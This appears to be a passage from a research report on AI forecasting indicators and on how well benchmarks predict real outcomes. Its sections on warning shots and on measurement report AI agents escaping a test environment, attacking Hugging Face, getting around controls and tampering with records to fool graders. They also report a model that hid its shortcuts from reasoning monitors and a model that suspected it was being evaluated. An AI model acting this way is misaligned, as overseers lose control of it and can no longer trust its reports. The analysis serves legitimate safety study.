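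Both groups underestimated AI. The table, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows the probability each group gave to the actual result. The first three rows cover benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
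| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four results were independent, together they would have been about 65 times as likely under the experts' probabilities as under the superforecasters'. But they all depended on how fast language models improved, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

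The superforecasters did better on climate technology. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, while the actual cost was $7.50. Both groups also expected far more carbon capture than took place, but the experts were further off. Over all the resolved questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that was not statistically significant. Because the experts did better on the AI questions, someone who looked only at those or only at these climate questions would have reached a different conclusion about which group forecast better, depending on the topic.

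The Forecasting Research Institute then compared each person's accuracy with their forecasts of long-run risk and found that the correlations were all close to zero. The most accurate quarter of participants didn't give consistently higher or lower estimates of the risk of catastrophe than the least accurate quarter, so a good record on these 38 questions gives us little reason to prefer someone's estimate of extinction risk.

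A lack of correlation between short-run skill and long-run forecasts doesn't prove that short-run skill is useless for long-run questions. Suppose the true risk is 5%, skilled forecasters all say 5%, and half of the unskilled ones say 1% and the other half 9%. The correlation between skill and forecast would be zero, even though the skilled forecasters were all right. The resolved questions may also have been poor measures of skill. Many were about unlikely events that didn't happen or numbers that changed slowly, and individual forecasters failed to beat a formula that extended the current trend.

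The result is even weaker evidence about indicators, because it compares people rather than events. Participants who predicted that an AI would reach gold level at the Olympiad could have had the same views on extinction as those who didn't, and all of them might still have doubled their estimate of AI risk on learning that it had. The question would then have been very informative. To test the indicator, researchers would have to find out whether AI progress in mathematics is correlated with later harm.

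More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, which will show whether people who forecast well over five to eight years have different views on long-run risk. One of these questions is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

### Milestones that arrived early

AI has already reached some of the milestones in the surveys that LEAP began in 2025. In November and December 2025, LEAP asked how well the best model would do on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected a score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

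A reader of the post pointed out that this apparent five years of progress in a few weeks came from a score on only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them. Earlier models had solved one each, but together they had solved three different problems. A jump on such a short test is weak evidence of a jump in general ability, even if benchmark scores reflect useful work well.

LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts, between August 18 and September 15, 2025, how likely AI was to solve or substantially assist in solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous mathematics problems that each carry a $1 million prize. The median expert gave this a 60% chance by 2040. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of one of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), in the newsletter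 Understanding AI, reported that he had found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, also confirmed it with computer checks, which he describes in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

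The event happened surprisingly early, though the fact that it happened doesn't make the 60% forecast wrong. If the chance had been the same every year, a 60% chance by the end of 2040 would imply only about a 7% chance by November 2026. Forecasters who expected AI to improve over time should have given an even lower chance for the earlier date.

These milestones may not be good evidence of AI's wider effects. A computer can check a proof, so developers can train a model on huge numbers of attempts at mathematics with reliable feedback. They can't train a model to run a hospital this way. A model could therefore get much better at proofs without improving nearly as much at the work that would transform an economy.

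### Whether LEAP's panelists changed their minds

LEAP has asked about wider effects twice, using a scale from forecaster Nate Silver that ranks technologies by their impact on society. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Panelists forecast the level AI will reach by 2040, in summer 2025 and between April 20 and May 11, 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of people who took part both times.

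| Group | Average level, 2025 | Average level, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts, which halved the gap between the two groups. Among individuals, 74% stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% rose by more than that and 11% fell by more.

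Panelists came to expect a larger impact during a period in which AI repeatedly beat forecasts. We can't tell from these averages which events changed their minds, because they were also seeing new products, rising investment and each other's arguments. The survey closed six months before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so it doesn't include their reaction to that.

LEAP could have made the comparison more useful by asking panelists in 2025 what impact they would forecast if AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem within two years. If they had said that this would raise their forecast by half a level, a repeat survey could now show whether it did. Without that answer, a small change in the forecast could mean either that panelists ignored the proof or that they never thought such proofs mattered.

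In the same 2026 survey, LEAP asked about a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR estimates how long a software task a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by the hours a human expert would need. The best figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. The median expert also gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

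LEAP also tracks measures closer to people's lives, but these can change for reasons unrelated to AI. Workers with up to a year of experience made up 15% of new hires at the top 15 technology companies in 2019 and 2023, but 7% when LEAP asked in late 2025. The median expert expects the share to stay near that level through 2040. Some panelists blamed AI, and others blamed the wider economy. Someone using this share as an indicator of AI's effect on jobs would need a comparison, such as hiring in similar occupations where AI is of little use.

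### The power-seeking question and the attack on Hugging Face

Two of the questions that FRI wrote from its expert interviews are about "warning shots", incidents that reveal a danger before it becomes a disaster. Incidents in 2026 came close enough to the events described in both to test the questions' wording.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three investigators from the AI safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored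 so that they could cheat on it.

FRI's power-seeking question resolves "yes" if, by 2050, developers try to disable or destroy one of their own AI systems after it shows at least one of seven behaviors. The $5 million threshold in the full wording, which McCaslin and colleagues reproduce, refers to the cost of developing the system, not the cost of shutting it down.

| Condition | What happened | Met? |
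|---|---|---|
| The developers made the system | An internal OpenAI research model drove most of the attack | Yes |
| It cost at least $5 million to develop | OpenAI published no cost but called the model similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its leading models | Almost certainly |
| It showed a listed behavior without being told to | The agents hacked an outside company and got around controls on their activities | Yes |
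| The developers then tried to disable or destroy it | OpenAI shut it down and locked away its weights, the numbers that make up the model | Yes, unless "disable" has to be permanent |

The scale comparison comes from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). A leading model of 2026 very probably cost more than $5 million, since McCaslin and colleagues cite an estimate of $35 million for training a game-playing system in 2017. On the last condition, OpenAI (2026) says it "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the model. OpenAI didn't destroy the model, but the question requires only an attempt to disable it.

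The question therefore seems to have resolved "yes" 24 years early, although an organizer could reasonably ask OpenAI about the cost first. It is less clear that the agents were seeking power. They had been given hacking tasks, some of them impossible, and were trying to get a passing score. Hacking is on the question's list whatever its purpose, so breaking into a computer to cheat on a test counts just as much as doing so to control the company.

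The answer also depended on what OpenAI did. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents hacked the company's own systems in late June. Staff who investigated an alert on June 27 advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. OpenAI took the affected service offline on July 5 and restarted the tests two days later. The behavior already fitted the question's list, but nobody had tried to disable the model, so the answer was still "no". A company that cared less about safety could have kept the answer at "no" by leaving the model running after the attack on Hugging Face.

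### The deception question

FRI's question about deceptive AI can resolve "yes" by 2030 in any of three ways. OpenAI's technical report says the agents sometimes tried to tamper with their outputs or records to hide their cheating. OpenAI found evidence that they tried to mislead the automated graders, but little evidence that they tried to mislead human reviewers.

| Way to reach "yes" | Evidence from July | Met? |
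|---|---|---|
| After an unintended action, an official inquiry finds that a top lab's system deceived, or may have deceived, its developers or deployers | OpenAI's own inquiry found attempts to trick automated graders | Only if tricking the grader counts as deceiving OpenAI |
| An unintended action causes at least $10,000 of damage, and an expert panel concludes that the system was hiding its plans from people | The outside investigators found tampering aimed at the automated scorer | Not on this evidence |
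| A top lab publicly reports that one of its most advanced systems was deceptive | OpenAI's report refers to "deception attempts" | Yes |

The third route is by far the easiest to meet, because it requires neither damage nor a human victim. A company could satisfy it by reporting one deceptive answer from a laboratory test in an ordinary safety report. Yet in their short summary of the question, McCaslin and colleagues write that the finding comes "after a costly incident". That is true of the second route, but the other two don't mention cost. A forecaster who relied on the summary would have imagined a much more serious event than the criteria require.

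The original concern was also narrower than the question, because the interviewee had described a system doing something bad or deceptive "at deployment" that later analysis shows wasn't a mistake. The July agents were in an internal test with many safeguards switched off. OpenAI later found that giving a model the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could reduce its rate of attacks in the same test more than a hundredfold. The incident is therefore better evidence of what such models will do without safeguards than of what customers will encounter.

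The two investigations also differ on how well the tampering worked. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained falsified passages, all on a small scale. That figure is rough, because the outside investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the records shown to its graders and monitors. The answer to the question is the same under either account, because the third route requires only a public report.

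### What the warning shots should change

Opinions differ on how alarming the attack was. OpenAI called it a "warning shot". One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called it a major warning shot that might be the last. Experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) said it was far from the worst behavior safety researchers fear.

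FRI's forecasters had said in advance how much a "yes" would change their estimate of AI-caused extinction by 2100. The table shows the average probability each group gave to the two events and the average factor by which a "yes" would multiply that estimate.

| Question | Superforecasters: chance of "yes" | Superforecasters: multiplier | Experts: chance of "yes" | Experts: multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
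| Power-seeking, by 2050 | 38% | 2.4 | 54% | 1.4 |
| Deception, by 2030 | 32% | 3.2 | 66% | 1.1 |

Taken literally, the two multipliers imply that the superforecasters should now be at least twice as worried as they were in 2023. The multipliers shouldn't be combined, because one incident triggered both questions. A few large individual changes may also account for much of the averages. Across all the interview-based questions the superforecasters rated, the middle half of their multipliers ranged from 1 (no change) to 1.5.

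For these two questions, FRI could check now, rather than in 2030, whether people update as they said they would, by asking the same eight superforecasters and 11 experts. It could ask those who haven't changed their estimates whether their conditional forecasts were wrong or whether the July attack was not the kind of event they had imagined. The second answer would mean that the questions need new criteria, even though they seem to have resolved correctly.

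### A checklist for accepting an indicator

1. Write down the distant outcome and what the indicator is for. An indicator that helps to forecast a risk may be useless for judging a policy or choosing whom to trust.
2. Explain why the indicator and the outcome should move together, and list the ways each could happen without the other.
3. Ask whether anyone could improve the indicator without improving the outcome. If developers can train a model to pass the test, don't use the test alone to decide whether the training worked.
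4. Look for past cases in which both the indicator and the outcome are known. If there are none, look for a nearer outcome that can be checked, and say openly that the rest is judgment.
5. Check whether the answer depends on a company noticing, admitting or stopping something. If it does, ask separately about the behavior itself.
6. Compare every condition with recent incidents. Rewrite the question if something has already satisfied it, or if a routine event could.
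7. Give the forecasters the full criteria, and make sure that any summary describes the easiest way to reach "yes".
8. Record what each answer would do to the forecast of the distant outcome, then ask the same people again soon after the indicator resolves.

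## Checking benchmark scores against real-world results

A benchmark score, like a surrogate endpoint in a clinical trial, stands in for something that takes longer to observe. Researchers have begun to check how well these scores predict real-world results.

### From a concern to a claim

Benchmark makers start with a concern, define a construct (the thing they want to measure), choose tasks that require it, and pick a metric to score the answers. Someone then uses the score to support a claim. For example, the concern might be that AI will help an untrained person make a dangerous virus.

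| Link | Example | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Concern to construct | How much a model improves a novice's laboratory work | The makers define "improves" loosely, or measure only what the model knows |
| Construct to task | Written questions about virology | The questions leave out the hard part, such as keeping cells alive |
| Task to metric | Share of answers that match a key | A model loses points for its formatting, or gains them by guessing |
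| Metric to claim | "This model gives novices expert help" | The score describes the model's answers, not what a novice can do with them |

One bad link is enough to make the claim unsafe. Perfect grading doesn't help if the questions leave out the hard part.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, looked for such failures in 445 benchmarks for language models. They searched the proceedings of six leading conferences up to 2024, used a language model to discard irrelevant papers, and had 29 experts review the rest.

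| What the makers did | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what they were measuring | 78.2% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |
| Scored at least some answers by exact match | 81.3% |
| Used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark was valid | 53.4% |
| Compared it with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |

Nearly half of the definitions (47.8%) were of contested ideas such as harmlessness, so only about 41% of the benchmarks measured something with a widely accepted definition.

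The shortage of statistical analysis matters most when people rank models. If one model gets 62 of 100 questions right and another gets 58, the margin of error on the difference is about 14 percentage points, so the ranking could easily be due to chance.

Benchmark scores can also be misleading when the questions come from a convenient source. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. It uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it won't predict how well the model handles large numbers.

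The review covers language model benchmarks in general, and only 8.1% of them are about alignment. It excludes benchmarks that companies release without peer review. When two experts reviewed the same paper, their agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The 53.4% figure includes makers who offered any evidence of validity, including an argument that their tasks resembled real work, so it doesn't mean that half of the benchmarks are valid.

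The same score can support one claim but not another. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a generally valid test of school mathematics, but they are less comfortable with using it as a test of logical reasoning.

### Safety scores that rise with general capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested whether safety benchmarks measure anything beyond general ability. "Safetywashing" is their word for presenting ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety. The test has three steps:

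1. Collect many models' scores on a range of capability benchmarks (Ren and colleagues used 12) and put them on a common scale.
2. Use principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most. Each model's value on this combination is its capability score. Among 26 chat models, it accounted for 71% of the variation.
3. Reverse any safety score for which lower is better, then calculate the rank correlation between the safety scores and the capability scores.

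| Benchmark | What it is supposed to test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Moral judgment | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get around safeguards | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful choices in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
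| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

About half of the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with capability. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. These figures describe models from 2024 and earlier, such as Llama 2 and Llama 3, so they are not a guide to current models.

A high correlation means a developer could raise the score just by training a bigger model. The improvement may still be real, since a model that knows more probably repeats fewer misconceptions. But the developer can't cite it as evidence of separate work on safety.

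A low correlation is harder to interpret. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that it is weak evidence about a benchmark's quality. A benchmark that assigned random scores would also have a correlation near zero. With only 26 models, a measured correlation of −0.31 could easily occur even if the true correlation were zero. A strongly negative correlation, as for WMDP, means that the benchmark measures capability but gives more capable models lower safety scores.

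The choice of metric alone can create the problem. Ren and colleagues compared two measures of calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score had a correlation of 0.955 with accuracy, while a metric that measured only the gap between confidence and accuracy had a correlation of 0.20. For example, if one model is right 90% of the time and always gives 90% confidence, and another is right 60% of the time and always gives 60%, both are perfectly calibrated. But the first gets a better Brier score (0.09 versus 0.24, where lower is better) because it is right more often.

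### Safety benchmarks that disagree

Two benchmarks meant to measure the same thing should rank models similarly. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested this by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 48 of which they could use. Capability benchmarks mostly agreed with one another, but safety benchmarks with the same label often didn't. For refusal, bias and unsafe content detection, many of the correlations were close to zero or negative.

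The word "bias" may cover several separate problems, so Desai and colleagues don't conclude that these benchmarks are badly made. But a buyer can't substitute one bias score for another.

In an analysis of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, sharing a format increased the similarity of two benchmarks' model rankings about twice as much as sharing a subject did. Benchmarks in which a language model grades free-form answers were especially similar to one another.

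The most worrying case is BBQ, the social bias test in the mapping to the EU code of practice. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to answer who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might answer John, but so might a model that reasons badly. BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning scores than with other bias scores, by 0.15 on average. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ is often the only bias result companies report when they release a model.

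Their method can also support a benchmark. Scores on OR-Bench, which tests whether a model refuses harmless requests, were much more closely related to scores on the other test of over-caution than to any kind of capability.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found that a program that always answers "unsafe" outscores five of the 21 real models tested on R-Judge. This benchmark asks a model to read records of what AI agents did and decide which were unsafe. Its main metric, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. The program catches every unsafe record, and 52.7% of its warnings are correct because 52.7% of the records are unsafe. Its F1 is therefore 2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527), or 0.69. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on safe and unsafe records, would give the program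 0.5, the same as guessing.

AgentHarm gives agents harmful tasks and scores them on how much of each task they complete, so an agent that tries to commit fraud and fails looks as safe as one that refuses. Wang and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, was the safest of 18 models on this measure. An auditor would also need its refusal rate to know whether it refused the tasks or tried and failed.

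Correlations between benchmark scores can be unreliable when few models are tested. Among the first seven models tested, those that did better on AgentHarm tended to do worse at recognizing safe records in R-Judge, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02.

Some newer benchmarks separate safety from capability. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between its safety score and models' ratings on the Arena leaderboard. This low correlation passes Ren and colleagues' test, but it doesn't show that the score predicts how models behave after release.

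### From refusal rates to exposure

Yu and colleagues turn their proposal to count real requests of each kind into a formula for exposure, or how often users receive a harmful answer:

exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests of that kind

They apply it to Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. The refusal rates come from AIR-Bench 2024, and the request shares come from *WildChat* (2024), a collection of a million chatbot conversations.

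| Category | Refusal rate | Share of requests | Exposure | Roughly one request in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 0.00001 | 91,000 |
| Hate | 95.1% | 0.14% | 0.00007 | 15,000 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 0.0012 | 830 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 0.0115 | 87 |

The refusal rates for violence and sexual content differ by only about four points, but exposure to sexual content is nearly ten times as high as exposure to violence.

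These figures come from the appendix of Yu and colleagues' paper because the main table contains a mistake. The main table lists a refusal rate of 80.6% and an exposure of 0.0115 for violence, and 84.8% and 0.0012 for sexual content. With those refusal rates, the formula would give exposures of about 0.0015 for violence and 0.0090 for sexual content. The appendix has the two refusal rates the other way round, and its exposures are correct, so the main table seems to have swapped the two categories' figures. The mistake makes violence look like the largest source of exposure, when sexual content is the largest with either set of refusal rates.

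The result also depends heavily on whose requests are counted. WildChat's users chatted through a public web page and agreed to have their conversations published. An automatic filter flagged 5.93% of the WildChat data as sexual, but 0.08% of ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users chose to share. With ShareGPT's percentages, exposure to sexual content would be 1.7 times exposure to violence instead of nearly ten times. With percentages from Open Assistant, another collection, exposure to violence would be greater than exposure to sexual content. Yu and colleagues warn about this kind of sampling bias and present the formula as an illustration rather than a precise estimate.

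The refusal rates are also out of date. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), a newer version of the benchmark, gives GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 perfect refusal scores for depictions of violence and for adult content. With these scores, the formula gives an exposure of zero, which is too optimistic because a model that refuses 100 out of 100 independent prompts could still fail about 3% of the time. If 5.93% of requests were sexual, a 3% failure rate on them would mean failures on up to one in 560 of all requests.

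Even with an accurate exposure figure, an auditor can't estimate harm without knowing what people do with the answers and how bad the results are. An adult who asks for a sexual story and gets one may not be harmed, while a single useful answer to someone planning an attack could be catastrophic.

Yu and colleagues try this for copyright. They imagine a service with 1,000 daily users and 3.65 million requests a year, and multiply these by four estimates:

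- the share of requests that try to get around safeguards (about 1%)
- how often such a request succeeds in producing copyrighted material (0.6%)
- the chance that an infringement leads to a lawsuit (about 0.2%)
- a typical award of $31,591

This comes to roughly $10,000 a year. But that figure uses a typical award, which is the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, and a few awards run into the millions. If awards are spread symmetrically on that scale, as the calculation assumes, the average award would be about 13 times the midpoint, and the expected cost would be well over $100,000 a year.

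In another example, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate responses 12.5% of the time in scenarios where a teenager has attempted suicide. Yu and colleagues nevertheless estimate that the potential harm from GPT-5.6 Sol is about 14 times as great, mainly because they assume that ChatGPT has 59% of the users and Claude 3%. A regulator deciding where to act first needs that estimate, but it would mislead a parent choosing between the two chatbots.

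### The biology trial

The most direct way to check a benchmark is to measure the outcome itself. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, which tested whether AI models help novices with laboratory tasks involved in producing a virus. In summer 2025, they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience up to 39 four-hour sessions to work through these tasks with a harmless virus. They randomly assigned 77 people to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without their usual safety filters.

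On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about laboratory work, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties (Götting and colleagues, 2025). Participants in the AI group could use o3, but access to AI made no clear difference to whether people completed the three core tasks. Four people with AI (5.2%) completed them, compared with five without it (6.6%).

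The benchmark may have measured the models' knowledge correctly, but the models' answers were a poor guide to what a novice could do with them. Hong and colleagues point out that experts write the benchmark questions, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. In one task, the models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials. Handling cells is also easier to learn by watching, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

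The trial doesn't show that the models were useless, because so few people finished that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues combined the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. People with AI also got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. These results are decent evidence against a huge effect from those models, but a modest effect could still matter if many people tried, and newer models may help more.

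Forecasters predicted the results no better than the benchmark did. Experts and superforecasters expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to finish.

### Working code and paid work

The comparison is easier for software, because a project's maintainers can say whether they would accept a piece of code. SWE-bench Verified gives AI agents real problems from open-source projects and runs automatic tests on their solutions. METR (2026) asked maintainers to review solutions written by agents from mid-2024 to late 2025, and found that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the tests. If the same held for a model with a score of 60%, maintainers would accept only about 30% of its solutions.

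The study was small, with four maintainers from three projects reviewing 296 contributions, according to The Decoder. Maintainers also disagree with one another. LeadDev reports that they approved only 68% of human-written solutions already known to be good, which METR allowed for in its estimate. METR also notes that the agents had no chance to respond to feedback, as a human programmer would, so the result doesn't prove that they couldn't have written acceptable code.

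Automatic tests can be too strict as well. METR assumed that maintainers would reject every solution that failed the tests, but OpenAI has found that some tests reject valid solutions because they check for one particular fix. The true share of usable solutions could therefore be somewhat higher than METR's method implies.

In METR's *Research Update* (2025), agents working on 18 real tasks often wrote code that worked but needed better tests, formatting or general quality before anyone could use it. This suggests that benchmark tests miss such problems, though benchmark makers can add checks for some of them. *SWE-Gate* (2026), for example, turns conditions that maintainers set during code review into separate automatic tests.

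The Remote Labor Index uses real freelance projects that clients paid for. Its score is the share of projects on which an AI agent's work is judged at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%.

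In late 2025, people could cite the 2.5% figure to argue that high benchmark scores meant little for real work, but that argument was much weaker a year later. The same could happen to the biology result, so a comparison with real outcomes needs a date, a list of the models tested, and repetition over time. The index also measures only the quality of finished work, not how many clients replace freelancers with AI or how freelancers' incomes change.

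All of these comparisons are about what models can do. Checking a score for honesty or obedience is harder because outsiders see little of the relevant behavior, though companies see most of it. The model may also behave differently when it is being measured.

### When measurement changes behavior

If developers penalize a model for admitting to bad behavior, it may learn to stop admitting it. Google described an example in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026). During one training run, Google mistakenly applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

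A safety team that relied on reading the reasoning would have thought the model had greatly improved. Suppose a model takes 100 shortcuts and leaves 11 of them out of its reasoning, so the team finds 89. If it later takes another 100 but leaves out 36, the team finds 64, a fall of 28%, although the model takes just as many shortcuts. Google gives this case as a reason not to penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. A team can also check for the problem by counting the shortcuts in the model's actions and comparing that count with the one from its reasoning.

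A model can also behave differently because it suspects it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation. This doesn't prove that the model behaved better because of that suspicion. It might have acted the same way without it, or it might raise the possibility just as often in ordinary use.

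A benchmark could greatly understate real-world misbehavior if models behave better when they suspect a test. Suppose a model misbehaves 1% of the time when it suspects a test and 10% of the time when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of test cases, its measured misbehavior rate will be about 1.4%. If it suspects a test in only 20% of ordinary use, its real rate will be 8.2%, about six times as high.

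Evaluators could compare the cases in which the model suspected a test with those in which it didn't. If it suspected a test 96% of the time, however, only 40 of 1,000 test cases would be in the second group, and those might be unusual in other ways. Evaluators would learn more by also measuring how often the model suspects a test during real work, and whether it behaves differently when it does. The developer would have to provide that evidence, because outside evaluators rarely see how people use a model after its release.

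## Assembling a balanced set of questions

An organizer who picks the highest-scoring questions can end up with 20 good questions about the same few topics. To avoid this, the organizer can start with the outcomes that matter, set a quota of questions for each, fill each quota with questions that draw on different kinds of evidence, and then remove questions that overlap.

### Setting the quotas

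The list of outcomes should come from people with different concerns. One possible source is *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which surveyed 272 AI experts using the Delphi method, in which panelists answer in rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. The experts considered 24 kinds of risk and judged that 18 have at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years on current trends. A set of 20 questions can't cover all 24, so the organizer has to merge some and leave others out.

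The shares in the Forecasting Research Institute's topic audit can serve as a first draft of the quotas. Applied to a set of 20 questions, they give these numbers:

| Topic | Using platform shares | Using expert-derived shares |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities and investment | 10 | 7 |
| Social, political and economic | 7 | 5 |
| Alignment | 2 | 4 |
| Harms from AI | 1 | 4 |

Changing the topic of only five questions makes a large difference to the smaller topics. With one question on harms, the organizer has to choose between accidents, deliberate misuse and damage that builds up slowly, whereas four questions can cover all three.

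The expert-derived quotas suit readers who are mainly worried about extinction. A labor ministry might reasonably give ten places to social and economic questions. The shares also reflect how many ideas people mentioned, not how much each idea matters. The organizer should therefore say who the set is for and explain the quotas.

Setting a quota for each topic before anyone drafts questions helps keep the set balanced, because capabilities questions are easy to write and will otherwise fill it. If the quota for alignment is four and nobody can write a fourth good question, the organizer should leave that slot empty and say so rather than fill it with another question about a benchmark score.

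### Using different kinds of evidence

Four questions on alignment can still share a weakness, for example if all four depend on what companies choose to publish. The organizer can spread the 20 questions over several kinds of evidence:

| Topic | Tests | Public records | Incidents | Surveys and judges | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities and investment | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Social, political and economic | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
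| Alignment | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Harms from AI | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

The four alignment questions might ask whether, by the end of 2028:

- auditors will detect at least eight of ten models that researchers have deliberately trained to hide a dangerous tendency
- the three largest AI companies will each publish how much computing power they spend on safety research
- an outside investigation will find that an AI agent evaded its operator's controls in ordinary use
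- a named panel will judge that current methods can keep the most capable models under control

Each of these can mislead in different ways: a model may recognize that it is being audited, a company may count ordinary product work as safety research, an incident may go unnoticed, and a panel's members may all overlook the same problem. But all four are less likely to be wrong at once than four audits would be.

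McCaslin and colleagues used a different kind of quota when they cut their question list for the main survey. They wanted at least one question that superforecasters found informative, one that experts did, one that both groups did, and one that might narrow the disagreement between the two groups. They also wanted a popular platform question and one picked at random from the bottom half of their own list. The random pick is worth copying, because if it does as well as the others, the organizer's selection method isn't working.

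### Finding duplicates

Questions with similar wording don't always provide similar information, so software that deletes apparent duplicates may delete the more useful question. *CruxBench* had several AI models write indicator questions for whether any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre would be returned by the end of the year. One model wrote a question about whether French police would identify or arrest a suspect, and another wrote one about whether they would arrest and charge a suspect. The two questions scored 0.92 for similarity, where 1 means identical. When police arrested two suspects, the market's forecast moved by 0.135 bits. The charges came four days later, when traders had already reacted, and the forecast moved by only 0.002 bits.

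Questions about different things can also have correlated answers. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) examined questions on whether it would be warmer on a later date at 29 French weather stations. The stations' temperatures have an average correlation of 0.93. If every pair of n measurements has a correlation of r, their average is as precise as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent measurements. The 29 stations are therefore equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones.

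The same could happen with the seven capabilities questions in the example. Ren and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.68 between capability benchmarks. Seven benchmark questions this strongly correlated would be worth about 1.4 independent ones. This is only a rough guide, because they compared models at one time instead of following progress over the years.

### Valuing a question by what it adds

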